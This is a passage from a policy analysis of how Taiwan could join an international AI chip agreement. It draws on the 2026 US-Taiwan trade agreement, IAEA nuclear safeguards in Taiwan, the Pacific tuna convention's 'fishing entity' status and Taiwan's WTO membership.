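Washington and Taipei could solve this with an amendment. Article 7.3 lets the two offices change the text by written agreement, and a change normally takes effect 60 days after the second side gives notice of its approval. The amendment could tie Taiwan's controls on AI chips to the AI agreement's limits instead of to BIS's current rules. For example, Taiwan could promise that, until both offices agree otherwise, it will report every AI processor that leaves the island. An amendment that important would presumably need another vote in Taiwan's legislature.

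### The bar on technology agreements with China

Paragraph 9 of Article 5.2 rules out "any agreements, partnerships, or other similar arrangements involving science and technology cooperation" between Taiwan and the authorities of "countries of concern". It lists artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum computing as examples of especially sensitive fields. The paragraph is sometimes described as a ban on AI agreements with China, but its wording is narrower in one respect and vaguer in another.

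The paragraph does not name China, and the agreement does not define "countries of concern", though it gives "covered nations" a precise legal meaning. The negotiators surely had China in mind, but the list of countries of concern could be longer than the four covered nations, and the agreement does not specify who draws it up.

An agreement to limit AI chips may not count as "science and technology cooperation". If Taiwan promised to count TSMC's shipments and refuse sales above a cap, it would be restricting trade, much as a government does under an arms control treaty. A joint laboratory with China for AI safety research would clearly fall under the ban, and a programme in which Taiwanese and Chinese engineers developed tamper-proof chip counters together might too. Drafters could put such joint work in a separate protocol that Taiwan did not join.

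Neither a new agreement between AIT and TECRO nor a unilateral declaration by Taiwan would be an arrangement with Chinese authorities, even if China belonged to the wider AI agreement. Taiwan could report its chip shipments to an international inspectorate without signing anything with Beijing. If Taiwan joined the AI agreement as a member alongside China, its membership might count as such an arrangement, because the two would then have obligations to each other about AI.

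Only the United States could complain if Taiwan breached the clause. If Washington had joined an AI agreement with Beijing, it would have little reason to punish Taiwan for helping to carry out that agreement, and a short exchange of letters could remove any doubt. If the United States stayed out, the clause would be a serious obstacle, because Washington could tell Taiwan not to cooperate even if China and European governments asked it to.

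The duty to align export controls could cause more trouble than the ban on cooperation. Suppose an AI agreement allowed China to buy 100,000 H200-class processors a year, but BIS had not yet changed its rules to permit the sales. Article 5.2 would still require Taiwan to align with the American controls, so BIS would have to update its rules before Taiwan could safely follow the AI agreement.

Two other clauses let AIT terminate the trade agreement and restore the earlier tariff. One applies if Taiwan enters a digital trade agreement with a covered nation, the other if it enters a new bilateral free trade or "preferential economic agreement" with one. A cap on AI chips would not normally count as any of these. A promise to supply China with a fixed number of chips on favourable terms might come closer, so the drafters of an AI agreement would do better to leave such guarantees out of anything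 Taiwan signs.

Article 4.4 could restrict inspections because it bars Taiwan from making American companies hand over technology or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. Taiwanese regulators may still demand software source code for a specific investigation or inspection, but the exception does not mention chip layouts. An inspectorate would probably need Washington's consent to get Nvidia's designs from TSMC. A request for only shipment counts would be easier to justify.

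### Remedies, ratification and the lost tariff

The agreement creates no tribunal. If one side believes the other has broken a promise, it can review the terms and "take action in accordance with its law", after consultations where practicable. Washington could raise tariffs on Taiwanese goods, for instance. Either side may also impose new tariffs for economic or national security reasons, even without a breach, and either can terminate the agreement with six months' notice.

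In practice these remedies favour the United States, which buys far more from Taiwan than it sells there and supplies most of Taiwan's weapons. Washington would therefore usually decide what alignment meant. It could enforce an AI obligation against Taipei quite effectively, but Taipei would have almost no way to hold Washington to the same obligation. Article 5.4 also gives Taiwan an incentive to cooperate, because the United States may take that cooperation into account when it administers its own export controls.

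The agreement does not bind Taiwan yet. It takes effect the day after both sides have given notice that they have completed their domestic procedures. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, those procedures include review by Taiwan's legislature. Newtalk's *美車何時進口零關稅？* (2026) reported that Cheng said on 26 November 2026 that the cabinet would send the agreement and a related memorandum on investment to the legislature only after the United States had finished a tariff investigation.

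The delay comes from the collapse of the tariff terms Taiwan had negotiated. Before the deal, the United States charged a "reciprocal" tariff of 20 percent on many Taiwanese goods, on top of its ordinary duty. Under the agreement, the two would total 15 percent, unless the ordinary duty was higher. The total tariff on a product with an ordinary duty of 4 percent would have fallen from 24 percent to 15.

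Later in February the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). The US government began to rebuild them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. In March USTR opened an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in Taiwan and other economies (USTR, 2026). A separate investigation into forced labour led to tariffs on 60 economies in July, including a 10 percent tariff on certain Taiwanese goods (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty*, 2026).

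The July tariff is not added to the ordinary duty, so the total on the product in the example is now 10 percent, less than Taiwan had agreed to. On 25 November USTR proposed returning the total to 15 percent. It will take comments until 5 January 2027 and hold hearings from 25 January. According to 台灣好新聞, if Taiwan's commitments do not satisfy USTR, it may instead charge 25 percent, minus the existing Section 301 tariff, on all Taiwanese goods.

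Cheng said the two sides had agreed to keep the original deal and that she was confident of the 15 percent rate, according to 東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案！* (2026). The November proposal also exempts 2,232 products, compared with 1,735 in the agreement. Taiwan may therefore get roughly the terms it negotiated, but they would come from an American agency's decision instead of the treaty-like agreement.

The main tariff issue for chips has always been Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security, rather than the reciprocal tariff. Washington applies Section 232 to semiconductors and electronics, which make up more than 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States. A memorandum that AIT and TECRO signed on 15 January 2026 promises Taiwan favourable treatment if the United States imposes a broad chip tariff. In return, Taiwanese companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion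 in the United States, according to Yee. The Supreme Court's ruling did not affect the memorandum.

USTR says the favourable treatment takes Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment" into account. This gives Taipei a reason to tighten its export controls before the trade agreement takes effect, and the ministry's November plan fits that incentive. But if Taiwan acts mainly to avoid a tariff, other governments have to consider what it would do without the threat. A clause approved by the legislature, with fixed limits for AI chips, would be better evidence of a lasting commitment than controls introduced during a tariff negotiation.

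### Pax Silica as a non-binding alternative

The United States has also brought Taiwan into a looser arrangement. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea and other countries signed its founding declaration, a non-binding statement of shared political aims. Taiwan took part in the group's first meeting as a guest contributor.

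The group held its second summit in Washington in June 2026. A senior American diplomat said there that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

An arrangement like this can easily include Taiwan, because the host decides whom to invite, nobody has to deposit an instrument of ratification, and Taiwan's legislature does not have to vote. The participants could agree on a common form for reporting AI chip shipments, and Taiwan could require exporters to file it under its own permit rules.

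But a non-binding declaration creates no legal duty, so Taiwan could stop reporting at any time. Beijing would also have little reason to trust data from a group whose American host wants to keep advanced chips among its partners. If an AI agreement included China, Pax Silica might help Taiwan and its customers prepare their records, but a body that Beijing accepted would have to check them.

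## Nuclear inspections in Taiwan after it lost its UN seat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for more than half a century, although Taiwan lost its place in the agency in 1971. The IAEA checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors could stay because of an agreement that the United States had also signed. Taiwan still worked secretly towards a bomb in the 1970s and 1980s, and stopped only under American pressure.

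### A ratification that Beijing calls illegal

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers and forbids its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those parties must also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting, on all their peaceful nuclear work. The Republic of China ratified the treaty in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the UN. The treaty's depositaries are the American, British and Russian governments, so Taipei could deposit its ratification in Washington rather than with the UN Secretary-General.

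When the General Assembly gave Taipei's UN seat to Beijing in October 1971, Taipei had not yet concluded the safeguards agreement that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. In December, the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted a Romanian resolution recognizing Beijing instead of Taipei. Taiwan's efforts to get the agreement were then "totally frustrated", as Van Doren wrote in *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant* (1972), a memo from the US arms control agency. The Board would clearly not approve any further agreement with Taipei.

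Beijing joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and called Taipei's ratification "illegal", according to a State Department assessment that the White House sent to Congress in 2014. Taiwan has promised to keep obeying the treaty anyway. President Obama wrote in the covering message, *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014), that Taiwan's political status prevents it from formally joining such treaties, but that the United States regards it as bound by this one and by the Biological Weapons Convention, which Taipei ratified in 1972. The American position relies on Taiwan's past ratifications and later promises, so Washington does not have to decide whether Taiwan is a state now.

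The IAEA uses footnotes to avoid taking a position on Taiwan's legal status. In its 2025 safeguards report, it gives a count of states and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. In the next footnote, it explains that the names in the report express no opinion on any territory's legal status. Beijing prefers the name "Taiwan, China", and Taipei has tolerated it because foreign suppliers would not sell Taiwan nuclear fuel without inspections.

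### The agreements that keep inspectors in Taiwan

Taiwan never got the single safeguards agreement that most parties to the treaty have. Four narrower arrangements do the same job.

| Arrangement | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor agreement, 1969 | IAEA and the Republic of China | A reactor from Canada, with its fuel and heavy water |
| Three-way agreement, 1971 | IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States | American nuclear supplies and whatever Taiwan makes with them |
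| Exchange of letters, 1998 | IAEA and Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council | Extra information and access for inspectors |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement, 2013 | AIT and TECRO | All nuclear activity in Taiwan |

The most important agreement is the one that the United States, Taiwan and the IAEA signed on 6 December 1971, six weeks after Taiwan lost its UN seat. The United States and Taiwan had cooperated on nuclear power since 1955, and they asked the IAEA to check that Taiwan used American supplies peacefully. The text appears in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), which specialists usually call by its document number, INFCIRC/158.

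Taiwan promises not to use anything on an agreed inventory for military purposes. The IAEA promises to apply safeguards to everything on the inventory. The United States suspends its own right to inspect those items while the agency safeguards them, and makes a matching promise about any plutonium that Taiwan sends back to it. Both governments must help the inspectors.

When American uranium fuel arrives in Taiwan, the two governments jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks. They report what the fuel contains, how much there is, who sent it and who received it. The agency then has 30 days to confirm that the fuel is on the inventory. The reactor is also on the inventory while the fuel is inside it. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which the inventory covers from the moment it forms. Uranium from another country also comes under safeguards if Taiwan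 uses it in an American reactor. The foreign direct product rule can similarly extend American export controls to chips that TSMC makes with American equipment.

If Taiwan breaks the agreement and does not correct the problem, the Board can use the penalties in the IAEA's statute, which include reporting the case to the UN Security Council. Any of the three parties can take a dispute to arbitration. If a party refuses to name an arbitrator, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one. Taiwan therefore has a legal remedy against Washington that the 2026 trade agreement does not give it. But any party, including the IAEA, can end the agreement with six months' notice.

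The three-way agreement survived partly because its definitions cover the 1955 cooperation agreement "or a new superseding agreement for cooperation". When Washington and Taipei replaced the 1955 agreement in 1972, the IAEA's safeguards carried over automatically, as Van Doren noted, without requiring a Board vote. The Taiwan Relations Act later kept the older agreements in force when Washington broke off relations with Taipei. In 2013, AIT and TECRO used the "superseding" wording again by declaring that their own agreement was a superseding one.

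Beijing objected to the inspections at first. According to a 1972 Romanian diplomatic document published by the University of Maryland, China would not deal with the IAEA unless the agency ended all contact with Taipei, including inspections. Romania considered the inspections a violation of the agency's December 1971 resolution. Another Romanian document, in the Wilson Center's archive, warned that if nobody objected to the published text of the three-way agreement, the IAEA's staff would conclude that the inspections could continue.

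IAEA staff continued their work "discreetly," in Van Doren's word, and inspected Taiwan in October 1972. Van Doren expected Beijing to insist on ending the inspections if it ever joined the agency, but they continued after it joined in 1984. Beijing probably wanted Taiwan inspected, since its diplomats had privately accused Washington in 1976 of helping Taiwan's nuclear ambitions.

A larger gap concerned supplies from countries other than the United States. These countries had to require safeguards on their nuclear exports but had no agreement of their own for applying safeguards in Taiwan. The United States let them use its agreement. In 1980, when West German companies wanted work on Taiwan's reactors, the IAEA told Bonn that German exports could be added to the three-way inventory. If a Japanese company sold Taiwan a reactor vessel today, Taiwan and the United States would report it to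 the IAEA as though it were American. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have all made such arrangements.

By the 2010s the IAEA was inspecting every nuclear plant in Taiwan, though Taiwan had no clear legal duty to allow this beyond its own reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 2013 agreement created that duty. It treats all nuclear material and equipment already in Taiwan as American-supplied and requires Taiwan to get US consent to import or make more. The agreement took effect on 22 June 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Agreement for Cooperation Between TECRO-AIT Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*.

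### Access by letter and a ban on enrichment

Another weakness of the original safeguards was that inspectors checked only what was on the inventory. In the 1990s the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, under which governments give it more information and let it visit places they have not declared as nuclear sites. States sign the protocol as a treaty with the agency, which Taiwan could not do. Instead, on 25 March 1998 the IAEA's head of safeguards wrote to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council and proposed applying the same measures. The chairman accepted by letter on 26 June. Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first to which the agency applied the measures.

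Beijing had been a member of the IAEA for 14 years by then. The exchange shows that an agency can gain new powers to inspect Taiwan even with China as a member, if it does so quietly, through an official's letter to a regulator.

The wider access lets the agency draw a stronger conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In 2024 it reached this conclusion for only 75 of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. According to the State Department's assessment, the agency had repeatedly reached the same conclusion about Taiwan, so on paper Taiwan has done better than many full members.

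The 2013 agreement also bars Taiwan from having facilities for enrichment or reprocessing, the two main ways to make the explosive material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Some countries want to keep these options because both processes also have civilian uses. A 2014 U.S. Senate hearing discussed whether Washington should make all its nuclear partners give them up, a condition known as the "gold standard".

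In return, the American side must try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. Neither side may use the agreement to gain an unfair commercial advantage. By contrast, under Article 5.2 of the 2026 trade agreement, only Taiwan has obligations concerning chip exports.

If the IAEA stopped inspecting for any reason, AIT and TECRO would immediately have to arrange an equivalent system. Until they did, the United States could review the design of nuclear plants, demand records and send its own inspectors, whom Taiwan could not unreasonably reject. If Taiwan seriously violated the agreement or tested a bomb, the United States could demand its material and equipment back, though it would have to pay their market value. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice, but the main controls would continue as long as the material stays in Taiwan.

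### The secret weapons work

These controls are strict partly because Taiwan broke earlier promises. China tested its first nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, and Taiwan's leaders doubted that American forces would deter an attack. Taiwan's military drew up plans for a bomb, according to Burr's *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (1999), a collection of declassified American documents. The physicist Ta-You Wu, a science adviser to Chiang Kai-shek, persuaded him to drop an early plan, arguing that it was too expensive and likely to cause a confrontation with Washington.

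Taiwan's military kept trying to develop nuclear weapons. In 1969 Canada sold a 40-megawatt research reactor to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which the military controlled. India used the same model to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. The CIA estimated in 1972 that Taiwan's reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The institute built a small laboratory that could separate plutonium, and Taiwan tried to buy a larger reprocessing plant from a West German company. The United States lobbied the West German government, which pressured the company into withdrawing in February 1973, and Taiwan gave up the purchase.

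That August an American official warned the Taiwanese that a reprocessing plant could end IAEA inspections in Taiwan. The IAEA would have to watch the plant so closely that it could no longer keep a low profile there, and it might then have to break off contact. The official expected this to endanger Taiwan's whole nuclear power programme.

By 1976 inspectors were worried about the institute. Rudolf Rometsch, who ran the IAEA's safeguards division, visited the reactor and found signs of secret reprocessing work, according to Burr's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007). Washington believed it had conclusive evidence that the institute was trying to acquire reprocessing technology, and in September it demanded that Taiwan stop. Taipei promised to do no more reprocessing-related work. By the following January the State Department had learned that the institute was in touch with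 a Dutch company about the same technology.

American experts inspected the institute that month. Around the same time, an inspector, probably from the IAEA, found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. The institute could have removed used fuel through it without the agency noticing. Inspectors had found no missing fuel, and they blamed poor Taiwanese cooperation more than the design of the safeguards.

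In March 1977 the Carter administration told Taiwan to shut down the research reactor temporarily, send its plutonium to the United States, end all work that could produce weapons material and put every nuclear site under the cooperation agreement. Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and then premier, gave in within weeks. Most of the institute's staff heard that the reactor had closed for routine maintenance. Washington later let the reactor restart under conditions that included stronger safeguards.

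The Americans kept checking, and in 1978 they suspected that a military research institute was secretly working on uranium enrichment. Chiang, by then president, told the American ambassador that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he gave a firmer promise that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

Taiwan began building another reprocessing facility in 1987. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, knew about the secret programme and was a CIA informant. He defected to the United States in January 1988, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials soon visited the institute and found a shielded laboratory for handling used fuel. The laboratory had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington made Taiwan dismantle it and close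 the research reactor, and had President Lee Teng-hui sign another pledge against nuclear weapons research. The story was public by March (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988), but Taiwan continued to deny that it had planned to make weapons.

The inspectors' findings in 1976 and 1977 gave Washington specific grounds for its demands, but the crucial information in 1988 came from a spy. At the time, the IAEA had no Additional Protocol in Taiwan, which would have helped it look beyond declared sites. It also had little power to make Taiwan change course, whereas the United States supplied most of the fuel for Taiwan's power reactors and protected the island from China. Burr argued in a 2007 article for the Carnegie Endowment that Taiwan's dependence on American protection let Washington intervene so often.

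### What a chip version would need

American companies supply TSMC with chipmaking tools, much as they once supplied Taiwan with reactors and fuel, and in both cases Washington can attach conditions. But with chips, American officials write the rules, investigate violations and keep most of the information to themselves, whereas the IAEA tells all its members what it has concluded about Taiwan's nuclear material.

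To copy the nuclear arrangement, AIT and TECRO would first need an agreement on chipmaking tools. Taiwan could promise that any plant using American tools would keep an inventory of the AI processors it made and report each shipment. In return, the United States could promise a reliable supply of tools and spare parts. TSMC would have good reason to want the nuclear agreement's clause against unfair commercial advantage, because it competes with Intel, an American company.

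The parties to the AI agreement would also have to create an inspection agency and empower it to work in places that are not members. The IAEA could enter the US-Taiwan arrangement because both governments asked it to. A new agency's founding text could likewise let it accept requests from AIT and TECRO as well as from states.

Getting the agency's agreement with Taiwan past Beijing would be harder than it was in 1971. Taipei signed the IAEA's two main agreements with Taiwan long ago, as the government of China, and a new agency would have no such agreements to build on. Following the 1998 letters, the agency's officials could write to Taiwan's economics ministry and agree on procedures. Alternatively, the agency could make an agreement with Washington alone, and Taiwan could promise AIT that it would admit the inspectors. In either case, drafters should copy the "superseding agreement" phrase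 so that a later change to the US-Taiwan text would not require another vote in the agency.

Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium in some ways. Inspectors have to measure plutonium, and small errors add up, whereas AI processors are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Taiwan also could not easily hide a leading-edge chip plant the way the institute hid a laboratory, though a few pallets of finished processors would be much easier to hide.

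The nuclear model works less well once chips leave Taiwan. Taiwan imported nuclear fuel and used it at home until it shut its last operating power reactor in May 2025. The used fuel is still there, so the IAEA can find nearly all of it at a few sites. TSMC's processors are sold worldwide, and the main worry is what foreign buyers do with them. Under the three-way agreement, an item can leave Taiwan's inventory for a third country only if the IAEA or an equivalent system will safeguard it there. If the same rule applied to chips, inspectors in Germany would have to take over monitoring of each processor that TSMC sent to a German data center. Sales to countries without inspectors would have to stop, or the agency would lose track of the chips.

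Washington also has less freedom to threaten Taiwan over chips than it had over nuclear fuel. In 1977 it could have cut off the fuel without doing much harm to the American economy. If it cut off TSMC's tools and spare parts today, Nvidia and Apple would soon run short of chips. Taiwan still relies on American weapons, so it could not ignore the threat, but it might reasonably doubt that a president would carry it out.

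The greatest difficulty is that the United States would not be a neutral guarantor of an AI agreement. It did not want Taiwan to build a bomb, so other governments could trust it to report cheating and to take over inspections if the IAEA left. But American companies buy more of TSMC's AI processors than anyone else, so Washington might ignore it if Taiwan under-reported shipments to Texas. Beijing would also be unlikely to accept American inspectors as replacements, so the agreement would have to name substitutes from a country that both governments trusted.

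## Fisheries and trade treaties written so that Taiwan can join

IAEA inspectors can work in Taiwan largely because the United States backs the arrangement. An AI agreement would depend less on US support if Taiwan could accept its obligations directly. Taiwan has done this as a "fishing entity" in a Pacific tuna treaty and as a "separate customs territory" in the World Trade Organization (WTO). The drafters used these terms to avoid the question of statehood, and China belongs to both.

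### How Taiwan became a "fishing entity"

Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fishing fleets. Tuna cross the waters of many countries, so catch limits work badly if a large fleet ignores them. According to a 2014 thesis by Ying-Ting Chen, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization warned in the early 1990s that excluding a major fleet for political reasons would weaken controls on high-seas fishing, and gave Taiwan as an example.

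The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement applies, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". The negotiators left "fishing entities" undefined and plural, but people generally accept that it means only Taiwan (Gullett 2009, *Fishing Industry*). Taiwan's government worried at first that the term might also cover private fishing companies. The text eased that worry because it sets duties that only a government could carry out, such as policing the ships that fly its flag.

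Fishing entities cannot sign the 1995 agreement, whose depositary is the UN Secretary-General. But the agreement gave negotiators of regional treaties a term they could use, "fishing entity". The term's first big test was a convention on tuna in the western and central Pacific, which governments negotiated between 1994 and 2000.

Taiwan stayed away from the first session because the other governments would not let it attend as the Republic of China. For the second session, in 1997, Beijing proposed "Taiwan, China" or "China-Taiwan", and Taiwan refused both. They settled on "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan uses at the Olympics. The organizers displayed no flags and seated the Taiwanese under T, between Solomon Islands and Tonga, which kept them away from the Chinese delegation. In 1999 Beijing tried again to reduce Taiwan to an observer, this time as "Taipei, China".

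On 4 September 2000, the conference adopted the convention, which created the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC). The vote was 19 to 2, with China abstaining. The next day, Taiwan's representative and the conference chairman signed a separate one-page document, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000). In it, the conference invited Chinese Taipei to take part "as a fishing entity", and Taiwan declared that it intended to accept the convention's rules once it had met its own legal requirements.

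Taiwan never signed WCPFC's *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*. Annex I instead lets a fishing entity agree to follow the convention's rules by delivering a "written instrument" to the depositary. The instrument takes effect after 30 days, and the entity can withdraw on a year's notice.

The depositary is New Zealand, which has recognized Beijing since 1972. Taiwan sent it the necessary notice on 2 November 2004, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*. New Zealand accepted the notice, and the ministry lists Chinese Taipei in a table headed "List of Participating States".

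### What a fishing entity can and cannot do

The convention distinguishes "contracting parties", which are mostly states, from "members of the commission", which include the contracting parties and Taiwan. Most of the convention's rules apply to all members, so Taiwan has nearly the same duties as a state. It must report its catches, control its vessels and follow the commission's decisions. The table compares Taiwan's rights with those of a state.

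| Right under the Pacific convention | State that is a party | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in decisions on catch limits | Yes | Yes |
| Propose an amendment | Yes | Yes |
| Ratify an amendment | Yes | No |
| Chair the commission | Yes | No |
| Help choose its headquarters and director | Yes | No |
| Help decide which new states to invite | Yes | No |
| Ask a panel to review a decision | Yes | Yes |
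| Take another member to court | Yes, under the law of the sea | No, arbitration only |
| Inspect another member's ships on the high seas | Yes | Only if that member has agreed |

Taiwan lost mostly ceremonial and constitutional rights, and it still has real influence over decisions. The commission can divide up the total catch only by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects, so in principle Taiwan could block such a decision by itself.

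The limit on dispute settlement is also fairly mild. Taiwan cannot use the courts open to states, but either side can take a dispute to final and binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague. If Japan accused Taiwan of letting its ships exceed their quota, for instance, either could start a case without the other's consent.

When the commission began to draw up rules for boarding and inspecting ships at sea, its members disagreed over whether Taiwan could send inspectors or only contracting parties could. The commission's staff concluded in WCPFC's *Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2005) that the convention gave this power to all members. But the procedures that the members adopted in 2006 apply between a contracting party and a fishing entity only if the contracting party notifies the commission that it wants them to.

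Seven parties have sent this notice, according to WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding & Inspection*. New Zealand was the first, in 2008, and Canada the most recent, in 2023. China is not among them. Both China and Taiwan have patrol ships on the commission's register, but under these procedures neither can board the other's fishing boats. An AI agreement could work despite a similar gap, as long as a neutral agency did the inspecting.

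### Why Beijing went along

China's boats fish for the same tuna as Taiwan's, so limits that left out Taiwan's fleet would have hurt them too. Beijing also could not easily stop the other governments, since they were willing to adopt the text by a vote. Beijing did get a name for Taiwan that does not suggest a separate state, and a final paragraph in the annex that limits Taiwan's participation "solely" to the purposes of the convention. Gullett writes that governments see the term "fishing entity" as leaving the idea of one China intact.

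The order of joining may also have helped, though the records conflict on when China joined. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade dates China's accession to 2 December 2004, a month after Taiwan's notice, while WCPFC's *Convention and Map* lists China among the states that had joined by November. The ministry also gives 2 December as the date the convention took effect for China, but the convention requires 30 days between accession and taking effect. China therefore probably acceded on 2 November, the same day Taiwan gave notice.

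### A weaker status in the Atlantic

The commission that manages Atlantic tuna offered Taiwan much less. Its 1966 convention is open only to governments that belong to the UN or one of its specialized agencies. Taiwan had attended as an observer since 1972, and in 1997 the commission created the status of "cooperating" party, entity or fishing entity, which Taiwan had to apply for every year. In 2000 Taiwan proposed that the status renew automatically unless the commission revoked it. The members did not adopt the proposal, and the following year they adopted a Chinese draft.

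When Ying-Ting Chen wrote in 2014, Taiwan still had only observer rights at the Atlantic commission's meetings, but it had the same duties to control its ships as full members. This would be a poor model for chips, because Taiwan's legislature would have little reason to approve limits on the island's most important company in return for a seat that other governments could take away each year.

Gullett observes that Taiwan has generally done better in fisheries bodies outside the UN system. The Indian Ocean tuna commission, which belongs to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, did not admit Taiwan, yet in 2005 it passed a resolution asking "Taiwan Province of China" to limit its catch of bigeye tuna to 35,000 tons.

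### A "separate customs territory" in the WTO

Taiwan had an easier legal argument in trade. The WTO's founding agreement is open to any state or "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its foreign trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, had a similar clause, and Hong Kong had belonged to GATT since 1986 without being a state.

Hong Kong joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with Britain's sponsorship. *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO* explains that Taiwan did not need a sponsor because it applied in its own right, under a different article, on 1 January 1990. It used the name "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", which lists the main islands it controls and makes no claim about China.

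Beijing objected that Taiwan had no right to apply alone. It insisted that members could consider Taiwan only after restoring China's place in the GATT, and only with Beijing's approval (Qin 1992, *GATT Membership for Taiwan*). China had asked for its place back in 1986, but the talks stalled after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Taiwan had a strong economic case because it traded more than mainland China in 1990 ($121.9 billion against $115.4 billion). In 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised to support its application.

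In 1992, the GATT's members compromised by setting up a working party to examine Taiwan's application, on the understanding that China would join first. Taiwan's WTO delegation, which publishes as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, says that the government then negotiated with 30 countries and that the working party held more than 200 meetings.

Trade ministers meeting in Doha approved China's WTO membership on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day. China became a member on 11 December and Taiwan on 1 January 2002. China joined first, as Beijing wanted, but Beijing had no power of approval over Taiwan's membership because China was not yet a member when the ministers decided.

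Taiwan's legislature approved the terms on 16 November. On 2 December "the Government of the Separate Customs Territory" deposited its ratification with the WTO's director-general, according to the notice in the WTO's *Protocol of Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan* (2001). The WTO, unlike the UN, could accept the ratification because its rules admit customs territories and its director-general serves as depositary.

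Taiwan is a full member of the WTO, with more rights than it has in the Pacific commission. Charnovitz (2006), in *Taiwan's WTO Membership and Its International Implications*, points out that Taiwan can bring a case against China before a WTO tribunal. China can also bring cases against Taiwan, so it could challenge Taiwan's export controls on chips, although WTO rules make an exception for national security. In return for these rights, Taiwan had to open its markets and accept the WTO's rules on matters such as tariffs and intellectual property.

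Beijing accepted this mainly because it badly wanted to join the WTO itself, and the countries whose approval it needed also wanted Taiwan in. The customs-territory label also fitted its view of Taiwan fairly well, since Hong Kong kept the same status after returning to Chinese rule in 1997. Charnovitz argues that China's and Taiwan's memberships do not amount to a treaty between them or change their legal relationship. By 2006, WTO membership had not helped Taiwan get into the World Health Organization.

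### The 2026 dispute over a name

An agreed name protects Taiwan only if other governments use it. In March 2026 Taiwan stayed away from a WTO ministerial conference in Cameroon after a dispute over its delegates' documents. The only detailed account is Taiwan's own *Statement on Visa Exemption Granted by the Host Member of the MC14* (2026), issued under its WTO name, the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu.

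On 21 February Cameroon issued enrolment documents that listed the delegates' nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China". Taiwan's ambassador met Cameroon's on 5 March, with help from the WTO's staff, and suggested alternatives from earlier conferences. Taiwan set a deadline of 16 March, and on 20 March it announced that it would not attend.

That evening Cameroon sent a document allowing the delegates to enter without visas. It misspelled several names and gave every delegate except Taiwan's ambassador the title "Ms.", although the delegation included ten men. Taiwan decided that the document had arrived too late and was too unreliable to use. The statement contains no accusation that Beijing arranged any of this.

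Taiwan kept its membership and its legal rights, but it missed the organization's most important meeting because one host used the wrong name. Taiwan would face the same risk in an AI agency that met in a different country each year.

### A sample clause for an AI agreement

An AI agreement could call Taiwan a "chip-fabricating entity", following the Pacific convention, or a "separate customs territory", following the WTO. Negotiators of a tuna treaty for the eastern Pacific faced a similar choice in 1999. Nicaragua proposed "separate customs territory", and Ecuador replied that a trade term might not suit a fisheries body. The negotiators eventually followed the Pacific convention's model. The trade term would suit chips better, because customs officers would carry out much of the agreement at Taiwan's ports.

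"Chip-fabricating entity" would bring back the earlier worry about private companies, because it describes TSMC more naturally than it describes Taiwan. Drafters could use it as the label and define it as a kind of customs territory, as the illustrative clause below does. The clause does not come from any treaty or proposal.

1. A "chip-fabricating entity" is a separate customs territory, other than a State, that controls its own exports and contains a plant making logic chips on a process of 7 nanometers or smaller. A company is not a chip-fabricating entity.
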